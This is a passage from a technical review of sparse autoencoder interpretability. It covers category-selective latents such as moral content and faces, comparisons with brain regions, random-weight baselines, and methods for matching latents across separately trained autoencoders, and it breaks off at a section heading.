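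The moral prompts and those about other norms all ended in "is morally", while the neutral ones mostly ended in phrases such as "is typically". Liga and colleagues swapped these endings and measured the 91 latents that the search had found in one dictionary of Llama 3.2 1B. The latents responded to the word "morally". Their mean activation on neutral prompts rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the last word became "morally", and on moral prompts it fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the last word became "typically".

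To test this more widely, they wrote new pairs whose two versions differ by only one to three tokens, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Five annotators, who did not know the purpose of each pair, judged which standard it involved. Of the 227 pairs that passed, 80 were moral, 107 involved other norms and 40 were descriptive, with nobody's conduct at issue. Each pair appeared with and without "morally" at the end. With the word, the latents' activation on descriptive pairs was 70% to 99% of their activation on moral pairs in all 14 dictionaries. For example, a phrase about a harvest after steady rain activated the latents almost as much as a moral phrase if it ended in "is morally". Without the word, their activation on moral pairs fell to between 1% and 33% of its level with the word.

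Results with other wordings fit the same explanation. In the typical dictionary, "ethically" produced about four fifths of the activation that "morally" did, "socially" about half and "logically" about a third. A sentence that opened with "Morally speaking" and ended in "is" produced hardly more activation than one with no cue. Liga and colleagues read the activations at the last token, so the large effect of the last word is not surprising. Researchers who read activations at the last token and let the last word differ between categories are likely to find latents for that word.

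The choice of comparison set made a large difference. Comparing moral pairs with other norms, all in the same "is morally" frame, produced smaller groups of latents that did respond more strongly to moral content. In 11 of the 14 dictionaries, their activation on descriptive pairs was 9% to 40% of their activation on moral pairs.

Liga and colleagues then ran a new search on the 227 pairs, using divisions among the other norms as a baseline. Any two groups of phrases differ in something, so some latents will separate them. If morality is just one more norm, the number of latents that separate moral pairs from the rest should be similar to the number that separate, for example, manners and prudence from taste and evidence. With "morally" in the prompt, the moral division yielded more latents than any division among the other norms in 12 of 14 dictionaries (two of these yielded almost no latents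 of either kind). Without the word, it did so in only 3. The word may bring out a moral distinction in the model, or it may just fit moral phrases better than it fits a remark about table manners. The results are consistent with both explanations.

In a final, causal test, Liga and colleagues measured how much more a model favours positive words, such as "acceptable", after the better version of a pair than after the worse one. They used half of the pairs to choose latents that separate moral pairs from other norms. They then removed those latents' contribution, kept the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and measured the change in preference on the other half. Without "morally" in the prompt, removal weakened the moral preference by 5% to 10% in 4 of the 10 dictionaries. It weakened the preference on other norms less or not at all and did not affect descriptive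 pairs. With the word, they found such an effect in 2 of the 10. If they had measured the effect on the pairs they used for selection, chance would have inflated it, and an effect this small could have been mostly luck.

They found no sign that the models have separate attention heads for morality (attention heads are the components that bring in information from earlier tokens). In each model, the ten heads that an initial search had ranked as most moral accounted for about the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms (a ratio of 1.00 with the word "morally", and 0.90 without it). They also selected new heads on half of the moral pairs and tested them on the other half, then did the same with the other norms. With the word "morally", heads chosen on moral pairs favoured the held-out moral pairs by a factor of 1.04, and heads chosen on other norms favoured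 held-out pairs of their own kind by 1.01. The similarity of these two factors suggests that the 1.04 does not reflect moral specialization.

An SAE may lack a latent for moral content even when the model itself distinguishes morality from manners. When completing "is a matter of", every model gave the highest probability to the standard the annotators had chosen in 81% to 92% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. But the SAE dictionaries captured very little of what changes between the two versions of a pair. With "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 dictionaries represented that change less accurately than if they had shown no change.

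### Selectivity for a category absent from training

A unit can also pass a careful selectivity test without having learned from any examples of the category. Khosla and Wehbe trained image networks from scratch, without category labels, to predict brain activity that other researchers had recorded with fMRI while people looked at photographs. One network learned to predict activity in the fusiform face area. Each of its output units (not SAE latents) predicts the activity of one voxel, a small cube of brain tissue.

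They scored each unit by how well its active region in a picture overlapped a labelled region, such as a head. The score, intersection over union (IoU), is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either, averaged over many images. The label set had no category for faces, so they used heads instead. In the network for the face area, "head" had the highest score of all the concepts, with a median IoU of about 0.13. For 2,192 units, "head" was the best-matching concept and its IoU was above the cut-off of 0.04.

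Khosla and Wehbe then removed every image containing a person, which left 17,325 of the 35,000 training images, and trained a new network. Its median IoU with heads fell by more than a third, to about 0.08, but "head" was still by far the best match, and 1,935 units passed the cut-off. The result held when they removed animals as well. The network's predictions for pictures with people in them did not get much worse. The number of units that passed understates the drop in IoU, because the cut-off is only 0.04, which a region of 25,000 pixels reaches if it contains a head of 1,000 pixels.

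Their explanation is that these units respond to general visual patterns, such as circles within circles, which are unusually pronounced in faces but also occur in other things. A network can learn these patterns from the other things and then respond most strongly when shown faces. They caution that the training signal came from the brains of people who had seen faces all their lives. The experiment therefore shows that the network itself didn't have to see faces to become selective for them, but not that this selectivity would develop without any experience of faces.

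Latent 301 might still respond to a round shape with two dark spots and a line below them, rather than to faces. Neither a higher score nor a held-out half can exclude this, because faces are nearly always the best example of that shape in ordinary photographs. Khosla and Wehbe compared their units with well over a thousand labelled concepts, including parts of faces, and heads were still the best match. That rules out the labelled alternatives, but lists of concepts don't include this shape. Pictures of wall sockets, car fronts and other objects in which people tend to see faces would be a harder test for the latent than more portraits.

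## Which category features have been found, and against what baselines

Sparse autoencoders produced face units years before researchers used them to interpret other networks. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a nine-layer autoencoder on 10 million unlabelled stills from YouTube videos. Its best face unit distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 74% for the best of 100,000 simple image filters and 64.8% for labelling every image a non-face. Other units responded to cat faces or human bodies.

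That network took in pixels and had to learn every step from pixels to faces. The SAE on encoder A has a single hidden layer and takes in A's activations, so A may already have done nearly all the processing needed to separate faces from other things. To find out what the SAE contributed, the researcher has to compare latent 301 with other ways of reading the same activations, including A's own neurons. She also needs to run the same procedure on a version of A with random weights, which has learned nothing.

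### Objects in photographs

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with three older methods on DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on patch activations from ImageNet photographs and fitted the older methods to the same kind of data. K-means sorts activation vectors into clusters and replaces each vector with the centre of its cluster. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SemiNMF) rebuilds each vector by adding up learned directions, as an SAE does, but isn't limited to a few directions per vector.

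The test images came from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined objects and labeled them with 151 classes, such as road, person and toilet. For each class, Beattie and colleagues chose the latent (or cluster, or component) that best predicted which patches belonged to it. They counted a class as recovered if the average precision was at least 0.3. They also measured purity, the share of a latent's 16 strongest patches that have the same label.

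| Method | Active per patch | Explained variance | Mean average precision | Classes recovered | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 49% | 0.03 | 3% | 0.80 |
| PCA | 256 | 71% | 0.09 | 8% | 0.61 |
| SemiNMF | 256 | 70% | 0.09 | 8% | 0.70 |
| L1 SAE | 379 | 83% | 0.22 | 26% | 0.75 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 6.5 | 41% | 0.32 | 41% | 0.81 |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE | 64 | 79% | 0.39 | 58% | 0.79 |

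The L1 SAE recovered about 40 classes and PCA about 12. K-means beat the L1 SAE on purity but recovered only about four classes. It had as many clusters as the SAE had latents, so a typical cluster covered a small group of very similar patches. For example, a cluster containing only clear blue sky would be pure but would miss every cloudy sky. The best cluster for "person" fired on roads.

The comparison with PCA favors the SAE, which had 16,384 latents to match against each class, while the best version of PCA had 256 components. A larger set is more likely to contain a good match by luck. The k-means results show that a large set isn't enough by itself, but k-means also allows only one active cluster per patch. Beattie and colleagues didn't test a set of 16,384 random directions, which would have shown how much of the SAE's lead comes from size. They also didn't test DINOv3's own 1,024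 neurons, which would have shown whether the classes needed any decomposition at all.

Explained variance predicted poorly which SAE would recover the most classes. The Matryoshka SAE explained half as much variance as the L1 SAE but recovered 1.5 times as many classes.

The encoder mattered at least as much as the type of SAE. On Perception Encoder, an image encoder that Meta trained with text, a Matryoshka TopK SAE explained 88% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the classes, compared with 58% on DINOv3. Most of the classes with a good latent on DINOv3 therefore lacked one on Perception Encoder. The gap may depend on the layer, since Perception Encoder's best representations are not at its output, according to its developers.

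Beattie and colleagues also trained SAEs on 56,300 photographs of fish and recovered 7 of 10 labelled body parts, with better results for parts that occur in more patches. On butterflies, they looked for latents that separate subspecies of two species that mimic each other's wing patterns. They ranked latents by how well they separated a pair, and a co-author who studies these butterflies examined the top five for each of three pairs. For each pair, three to five of these latents matched a trait that biologists already use to tell the two apart. Neither test included the older, simpler decomposition methods, which might have found the same traits.

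### Face, place, body and food regions of the brain

Another way to check a category latent is to compare it with a brain region that responds to the same category. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, trained an SAE on every layer of six image models, including two versions of CLIP. They ran the models on photographs that eight people had viewed in an fMRI scanner, up to 10,000 per person. For each voxel, they searched for the latent with the most similar responses across the photographs, measured by cosine similarity after standardizing both sets of responses, which is equivalent to ordinary correlation.

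The highest similarity for any voxel was 0.76. The average over voxels was only 0.24, even though each voxel could be paired with the best latent from any of the six models. With CLIP's vision transformer alone, the average was 0.23.

Searching so many latents for the best match to each voxel will produce some similarity by chance. Mao and colleagues used 16 latents for each number in the activation vector, so a twelve-layer model with 768 numbers per layer has about 147,000 latents. Shuffling 9,000 photographs would still leave the best of 147,000 unrelated latents with a correlation of about 0.05. The real average is well above this, but shuffling is an easy baseline to beat because almost any direction in a good image model will track something in the photographs that also affects the brain. Comparing the latents with an equal number of random directions in the same layers would be a harder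 test.

That test matters here because Mao and colleagues left out the ReLU step when computing the similarities. Without it, a latent is a weighted sum of the model's neurons and is almost never exactly zero. The result therefore applies to the directions the SAE learned, and the sparse activations might match the voxels better or worse.

The category analysis used latents from the last layer of CLIP's vision transformer that best matched voxels in brain regions selective for faces, bodies, scenes, written words and food. The five images that activated each latent most strongly were of the expected category, but five images cannot show how often a latent fires on other things.

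Mao and colleagues also found that the ranking of the models depends on the measure. CLIP's vision transformer had the highest average similarity to individual voxels. They also compared the similarities among the matched latents with those among the voxels, taking the voxel similarities from a model trained to predict the voxels' responses. CLIP's vision transformer came last on this measure, with 0.19. MAE, an image model that learns by filling in missing patches, scored highest, with 0.50.

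Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026) got less favourable results for SAEs in *Prototypes of the Mind*, using recordings from the same brain dataset. Their method breaks DINOv3's activations into 1,000 "prototypes", directions much like those of an SAE, which they train to predict the next image patch instead of reconstructing the current one. They then fitted a linear model to predict each voxel's response, and for each region looked at the five prototypes or SAE latents with the largest weights.

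The SAE latents often responded to a mix of categories. For the occipital face area, another face-selective region, the top latents responded to text as well as faces. For the extrastriate body area, they responded to close-up faces or to animals that weren't moving much. The latents for the parahippocampal place area were less mixed, responding mostly to outdoor scenes. The top prototypes were more consistent, with close-up faces for the face area and sports scenes for the body area. PCA components showed no clear categories.

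The two studies chose latents in different ways, which may explain part of the disagreement. Mao and colleagues took the latent that best matches a voxel by itself, while Chen and colleagues took those with the largest weights in a model that uses all latents together. If a region responds strongly to faces and weakly to text, a pure face latent might match it best, but a latent for both faces and text could also get a large weight in the combined model because it accounts for the response to text. The same dictionary could therefore seem to represent faces separately under the first method but together with text under the second. The studies also used different encoders and face regions.

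Chen and colleagues compared the SAE with their own prototype method and judged the SAE by looking at images. They state that the prototypes predict brain responses better than the SAE does, but their tables include no score for the SAE. Many of the prototypes with large weights for the visual word form area unexpectedly showed food.

### Category-selective units without an SAE

An image network's own units can match these brain regions without an SAE. In one late layer of the self-supervised network that Prince and colleagues trained, 35.7% of units passed the localizer test for faces, bodies, scenes or words.

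Prince and colleagues ran the same test on an untrained copy of the network with random weights, and 14.6% of the units in that layer passed. These units were about half as selective as the trained network's (an average t value of 6.6, compared with 13.4), and their selectivity disappeared on the second set of images, while the trained network's units kept theirs. Someone who used only the first set could have concluded that a network can be selective for faces without training.

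*Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* (Janini and Cichy, 2026) reports face and scene units in eight ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. In the final layer tested, about 3.6% of units responded more to faces than to scenes or objects, and 3.2% responded more to scenes than to faces or objects. On average, these units kept their preferences on two further image sets, while units from earlier layers or from an untrained network did not.

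They then showed 40 kinds of image, including scenes, animals, round and angular chairs, and objects that seem to have a face, to the networks and to 32 people in a scanner. Across the 40 kinds, the average response of the face units correlated at 0.73 with that of the fusiform face area, and the average response of the scene units correlated at 0.93 with that of the parahippocampal place area. When the preferred category was excluded, the correlations were still 0.59 and 0.83, so the units also resemble the brain regions in how they respond to other things. For example, both the face units and the face area responded more to round objects than to angular ones.

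These correlations can't be compared directly with the much lower 0.24 that Mao and colleagues report for latents. Janini and Cichy averaged over many units, images and people, which removes noise, while Mao and colleagues matched single latents to single voxels. To learn what an SAE adds, researchers would have to score the neurons and latents of one encoder on the same images. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* made this kind of comparison for text, and the raw coordinates detected the classes better than the latents did.

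In the invented example, the researcher could score A's 768 neurons the same way she scored the latents. If the best neuron fired on 440 of the 500 faces and on 110 other images, the SAE would have added little to face detection. If it fired on 300 faces and most of the dogs, the SAE would have separated faces from dogs, which the neuron mixes. She should also account for there being fewer neurons than latents, since the best of 768 random scores would typically reach only about z = 3, compared with about z = 4 for the best of 16,384.

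### School subjects in language models

Most studies look for category latents in finished models. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) asked when these latents appear during training and how large a model has to be to have them. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public copies from many stages of training, and recorded activations at the last token of each of 26,074 exam questions on subjects such as physics, law and history. They trained an SAE with 512 latents on the finished version of the largest, 12-billion-parameter model. The SAE allowed only one active latent per question, which makes it close to a clustering method. A language model then labeled each latent, and they matched the labels to nine subjects by similarity of meaning.

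Fewer than 3% of the subject latents were active during the first 1,000 training steps, and more than 99% were active by the end, after 143,000 steps. The share fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000. Among finished models, the share was under 5% for those with fewer than 200 million parameters and about 95% at 410 million.

Every training stage and model size was measured with the SAE from the finished 12-billion-parameter model. The curves therefore show when a model's activations start to resemble those of the finished 12-billion-parameter model, which may not be when the categories first appear. An early version might separate history from physics along other directions, and this method would miss it. The dip after step 20,000 may reflect a temporary shift in the model's directions, since the model is unlikely to have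 forgotten a third of its subjects and then relearned them. Sawmya and colleagues also suggest a reorganization of the representations as one possible cause.

The jump at 410 million parameters has a similar problem. To apply the SAE to a smaller model, they first rotated that model's activations to match the largest model's as closely as possible. They then checked how well the rotated activations reproduced the similarities between questions in the largest model. Agreement was only 0.34 for the smallest model and rose sharply from 410 million parameters onward, the size at which the latents appear. The jump may therefore reflect a better fit between models instead of new categories. Training a separate SAE on each model and scoring its latents against the questions' own subject labels would avoid this problem.

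The latents were also only loosely linked to their subjects. Two of the three latents counted for history are labeled "Comparative Analysis" and "Social Dynamics and Influence", and one of the chemistry latents is labeled "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis". Each label had to pass a check on only ten questions.

### Networks with random weights

A latent can have an accurate verbal description even if the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE, then scored how well the descriptions predicted which words in new texts activate those latents. The random copies of the larger models scored about the same as the trained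 versions, but the random copy of the smallest model scored lower.

Heap and colleagues also tested a control in which every word got a new random input vector each time it occurred, and the scores fell to nearly chance. This suggests that the random copies did well because a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time. An SAE can therefore have a latent for the word "river", and the description "fires on the word river" will be correct.

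They tested this with an entropy like that in LAPE, but computed over tokens instead of languages, so a latent that fires on only a few different tokens has low entropy. In the trained models, the entropy increased in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract properties. In the random copies, it tended to be lower, and the latents didn't become more complex with depth.

A random network could therefore seem to have a latent for a category that a few words identify, such as chemistry. A category that depends on how words combine is a better test. For example, the words "She took the purse" don't show on their own whether a woman stole the purse or picked up her own bag.

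### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. Their main tests used Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. One baseline freezes the decoder's directions at their random starting values. Another trains them but keeps each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The third freezes the encoder's directions at random values, so training changes only the thresholds and the decoder.

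The baselines scored close to the fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with individual latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted edits to the model. Their explained variance was 0.79 against 0.85.

Some of these baselines are less random than they sound. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point. This allows substantial learning, because Gemma's activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, positive or negative. With a random decoder, training can still change which inputs activate each latent.

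The random encoder is the most relevant baseline for a claim about selectivity, because the encoder alone determines when a latent fires. The researcher could give A's SAE random encoder directions, train the rest, and search the new set of 16,384 latents for the best face detector. If that latent also fired on about 450 of the 500 faces and 95 other images, latent 301 would still be a good face detector, but she could not attribute its selectivity to the directions the SAE had learned.

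Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, where they knew the true features. They put 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and of active latents. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE closely matched only 3. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from directions that are mostly wrong, which helps explain why partly random SAEs do so well on real models.

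In a second version, the most common features could occur up to 20,000 times as often as the rarest. The TopK SAE then recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, although all the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The Matryoshka SAE did poorly here, although Matryoshka SAEs did best on ADE20K. This may be because the artificial features were independent of one another, whereas Matryoshka SAEs are designed for general features that include specific ones.

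The absence of a latent for a rare category, such as oboes, is therefore weak evidence that the encoder doesn't represent that category. If A's dictionary has an oboe latent and B's doesn't, both encoders may still represent oboes.

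## Matching features between separately trained autoencoders

Researchers matched neurons between networks before they matched SAE latents. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained the same image network from different random starts and correlated the units' responses to the same images. They found that only some units reappeared in other networks. Researchers match SAE latents in much the same way. They run both encoders on the same images, pair latents based on how strongly their activations correlate, and check the pairs on held-out images.

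### Correlating activations

After 10,000 images, she has a list of 10,000 activations for every latent in both dictionaries. She removes latents that never fire, because a correlation is undefined if one of the lists never varies. For latent i of A and latent j of B, the correlation is:

r_ij = mean[(a_i − m_i)(b_j − m_j)] / (s_i s_j)

Here a_i and b_j are the two latents' activations on an image, m_i and m_j are their averages, s_i and s_j are their standard deviations, and the mean runs over all images.

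Suppose latent 301 of A fires on 545 images, latent 7,212 of B fires on 550, and 420 of these images are shared. If each latent's activation is constant whenever it fires, the correlation is 0.75. Only one of the two latents fires on 255 images, and a correlation over just the 420 shared images would hide that disagreement. For this reason, Ognev and colleagues keep the zeros, even though they make up most of the activations.

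Whole images are easy to line up between models, but patches are harder because one model might split an image into a 14 × 14 grid and another into a 16 × 16 grid. A researcher would then have to combine patches into larger regions or use one number per image for each latent. Language models raise the same problem if they split text into different tokens. For example, one might split "unhappiness" after "un" and another after "unhappi". The researcher could take each latent's largest activation over the whole word, but this hides which part of the word the latent responds to. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) and *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) avoid the problem by comparing only models that split text in the same way.

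Two models may process the same token at different positions. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia with Mamba, a language model without attention heads, and found that Mamba often stores information about a token at the next position. A latent that fires one token later than its counterpart could correlate weakly with it.

A researcher matching features also has to choose which layers to compare. For each Pythia latent, Wang and colleagues searched all 24 layers of Mamba and usually found the best match at about the same relative depth. Searching every layer avoids missing a match at an unexpected depth, but it increases the number of candidates, here to about 590,000, which makes chance matches more likely.

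How well two latents match also depends on the test inputs. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) trained five SAEs on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model. They measured how much of a latent corresponds to a particular partner latent, first in stories about animals and then in stories about family. The amount differed significantly between the two kinds of story in 91 of 120 tests.

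As in the search for face latents, she pairs the latents using half of the images and recalculates the correlations on the other half, so that chance doesn't inflate them. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) also score their best matches on held-out data, using five different splits.

### Comparing directions instead

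If two SAEs come from the same layer of the same model, the researcher can compare their latents' decoder directions. Both sets of directions refer to the same neurons, so a cosine near 1 means that two latents change the activation vector in nearly the same direction. She can't calculate a cosine between A's directions and B's, because A's have 768 numbers and B's have 1,024. Even if the lengths were equal, the cosine could miss a match. Suppose she copied A, shuffled the copy's 768 neurons and rewired the other layers to fit. The copy would give exactly the same outputs as A, but its face direction would typically have a cosine near zero with A's.

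Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, even within one model, two latents from SAEs with perfect reconstruction can have identical directions but never fire together, or have perpendicular directions but always fire in proportion. The first case could happen if one SAE had a latent for children's faces and the other had one for adults' faces, both pointing along the general face direction.

*Feature Lottery?* (2026) found that, when matched by direction, the random starting version of an SAE on Pythia-160M already had an average cosine of 0.895 with the finished version. Direction was therefore almost useless for tracking how the latents developed. Matching by activation showed much larger changes, with agreement rising from 0.13 to 1.0 as a TopK SAE was trained.

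A pairing tends to score best on the measure used to produce it. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched the latents of retrained SAEs on CLIP once by direction and once by activation. For one type of SAE, matching by direction gave an average cosine of 0.69 between directions and an activation similarity of 0.65, while matching by activation gave 0.64 and 0.67. The SAE types ranked in the same order under both pairings. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter rule within one model, counting a latent as shared only if the encoder and decoder directions both lead to the same partner, each with a cosine above 0.7.

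### Choosing the pairs

Once she has the correlations, the researcher needs a rule for turning them into pairs. Three latents from each dictionary are enough to show how the rules differ:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

| Rule | Partner of A1 | Partner of A2 | Partner of A3 | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
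| Best match | B1 | B1 | B3 | 0.66 |
| Greedy | B1 | B2 | B3 | 0.50 |
| Optimal one-to-one | B2 | B1 | B3 | 0.64 |
| Mutual best match | B1 | none | B3 | 0.60 |

Best match pairs each latent in autoencoder A with its most correlated latent in B, even if that latent is already paired. Greedy matching pairs the two latents with the highest correlation in the table, removes both and repeats. It first pairs A1 with B1 at 0.80, which leaves A2 with B2 at 0.30. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation. Compared with greedy matching, it lowers A1's correlation by 0.05 and raises A2's by 0.48.

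For the same set of latents, the best-match average is never lower than the average from a one-to-one assignment, so Ognev and colleagues use it as an upper limit on what any one-to-one matching of separate SAEs could achieve. But the best-match average depends on which SAE the search starts from. In the example, it is 0.65 when starting from B. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it was 0.68 from Pythia to Mamba and 0.74 from Mamba to Pythia, a difference they attribute to Mamba's larger share of simple latents.

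The Hungarian algorithm maximizes the total similarity across all pairs, so it pairs A1 with B2 even though B1 fits A1 better. This suits a comparison of whole dictionaries, but researchers making a claim about one latent, such as 301, should also report its best match.

For SAEs trained on the same model, the choice of matching rule often makes little difference. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports almost the same set of matched latents with best match and with the Hungarian algorithm. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found slightly higher similarities with best match, and the increase came from latents whose best match was already paired with another latent. Both comparisons used decoder directions. The choice could matter more when the dictionaries come from different models and one splits categories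 more finely than the other.

Mutual best match keeps a pair only if each latent is the other's best match. Unlike the Hungarian algorithm, this rule can leave latents unmatched, which is appropriate if some have no counterpart. Dravid and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, used a looser version to find neurons common to several image models. They ran the models on 1,600 images from an image generator and kept pairs in which each neuron was among the other's five nearest. A neuron in the generator counted as common if it had such a match in every other model. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) extends this work to larger image and language models.

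### One latent with several partners

Feature splitting makes a good correspondence look weak. Suppose A has a latent that fires on all 500 faces, and B has five latents that each fire on a different 100 of them. If the activations are equally strong, A's latent has a correlation of only 0.44 with each of B's five. A one-to-one assignment pairs it with one of the five and leaves the other four with unrelated partners. Matching each of B's latents to its most correlated latent in A gives all five the same partner, which is a useful sign of splitting. The sum of the five activations has a correlation of 1 with A's latent.

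Li and colleagues suspected something similar in neurons. One network might represent the range of human faces with six filters and another with five, so no filter would have an exact partner. Removing many-to-one pairs, as Lan and colleagues do in their main results, would discard most of the evidence for such a correspondence.

Optimal transport handles these cases by allowing partial matches. Each latent has a weight, and the method moves the weight of A's latents to B's over the smallest total distance, where similar latents are closer together. Longon and colleagues give all latents in a dictionary equal weight. If the dictionaries are also the same size, the best solution is the Hungarian assignment.

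One test of feature matching used pairs of toy networks that compressed 64 known features. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all the features, and their SAE latents had a matching score close to 1, far above the score for their neurons. With 8 neurons, the latents matched less well than the neurons did, perhaps because the two networks had learned different features.

Suvorikova and colleagues instead weight each latent by its average squared activation, so strong and frequent latents count for more. In two SAEs of TinyStories-1M, they compared two latents that responded strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". In family stories, 99% of the first latent's weight was matched to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's weight. A single correlation would not show this asymmetry.

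The method can also represent absorption. Suppose B's beard latent has absorbed the face component of bearded faces, while A's face and beard latents are separate. If bearded faces account for a fifth of the weight of A's face latent, the ideal solution assigns that fifth to B's beard latent and the rest to B's face latent. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this for four such latents in isolation, but a full dictionary has thousands of others that could receive some of the same weight.

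### Other measures of a match

The overlap between the inputs that most strongly activate two latents is a simpler measure than correlation. Researchers usually measure it with the Jaccard index, which is the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in either. If 30 of the top 50 images are the same, the index is 30/70, or 0.43. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a median of 0.569 for 590 latents of a dictionary shared by several language models. For sets of equal size, that means about 73% of the top inputs are the same. The overlap is easy to check by eye, but it leaves out weaker activations, where two latents may differ most.

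Lan and colleagues also test whether the matched latents are arranged similarly in the two models. They pair latents by activation, then compare the decoder directions of all the matched latents using two scores that don't require the models to share axes. One is representational similarity analysis (RSA), applied to the latents' directions instead of to inputs. If the arrangements are similar and A's face latent lies closer to its hand latent than to its car latent, the same should be true of their partners in B.

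The other score, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions. It then finds the weighted sums of A's dimensions and of B's that correlate most strongly across the matched pairs, and averages those correlations. SVCCA is more lenient than RSA because its weights can stretch a space as well as rotate it. For one pair of layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195. Both fell below 0.01 when Lan and colleagues paired the same latents at random.

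Features can be well correlated in pairs and still be arranged differently in each model. Lan and colleagues mention sets with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 and an SVCCA score of only 0.03. The high scores also come from a selected part of each dictionary, because Lan and colleagues removed many-to-one pairs, pairs that respond mainly to things such as punctuation, and pairs whose strongest tokens had no word in common, which typically left about 20%. In a test with two SAEs of the same small model, removing pairs for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94.

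### Matches that arise by chance

Rare latents are the most likely to match by chance. Suppose a latent in autoencoder A fires on 10 of the 10,000 images, and all 16,384 latents in autoencoder B are equally rare and unrelated to it. Each B latent has about a 1% chance of sharing at least one image with the A latent, so about 164 of them will. If activation strengths are equal, one shared image gives a correlation of about 0.1 and two give about 0.2. The chance that at least one B latent shares two images is nearly 50%.

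Latent 301 fires on 545 images. Among 16,384 unrelated latents that fire equally often, the highest correlation with it would typically be only about 0.04, so a correlation of 0.2 is far above chance. The same correlation would be unremarkable for a latent that fires on only 10 images.

Unequal activations make the problem worse. Suppose each rare latent responds to one of its ten images ten times as strongly as to the other nine. Two latents that share only their strongest image then have a correlation of 0.92. Among 16,384 unrelated latents, one or two would have the same strongest image as A's latent by chance. Held-out images would usually show that such a match is false, but a latent this rare fires on only about five images in each half, too few to confirm a real match very precisely.

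A low fixed cut-off doesn't rule out chance matches between rare latents. Lan and colleagues discard pairs with a correlation below 0.1, and their Gemma comparisons use 22,500 tokens and dictionaries of 16,384 latents. If every latent fired on 8 of those tokens at random, each would share one token with about 47 unrelated latents in the other dictionary, and that single shared token would be enough to pass the cut-off. Requiring both latents to have a word in common among the tokens that activate them most strongly would not remove all of these matches, because the shared token may be among the strongest for both.

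Measures that compare whole sets of features also have chance levels, which are higher for small sets. When Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs in two Pythia models, SVCCA averaged 0.05 for 228 latents related to time and 0.15 for 24 related to emotions. In two Gemma models, 21 latents for countries scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, but the difference was not significant.

The researcher can measure the chance level for her own latents by shuffling the order of the images for B alone and repeating the whole search. Each latent still fires as often and as strongly as before, but the two models' activations are no longer paired by image. She should compare each real match with shuffled matches for latents that fire about equally often. Ognev and colleagues require both latents to fire at least 10 times, which excludes the rarest latents but not the one in the example.

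As a baseline, Wang and colleagues used a random SAE with the same number of latents as Mamba's SAE and the same number active at once. The average best correlation with Pythia's latents was almost certainly below 0.2, compared with 0.68 for the trained SAEs. This baseline is harder to beat than shuffling because a random SAE still receives the model's real activations.

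## How closely features agree across retraining and across models

Shuffling the images gives the lower reference point for judging a match between encoders A and B. The upper reference point is the seed ceiling, which is the agreement between SAEs of one model that differ only in their random start. It is below 1 because even these SAEs don't agree perfectly. Suppose the researcher retrains A's SAE from a new random start, and the new latent that best matches latent 301 has a correlation of 0.80 with it. A correlation of 0.75 between latent 301 and a latent of B would then be nearly as high as she could expect, even if A and B represented faces identically.

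### One model, two autoencoders

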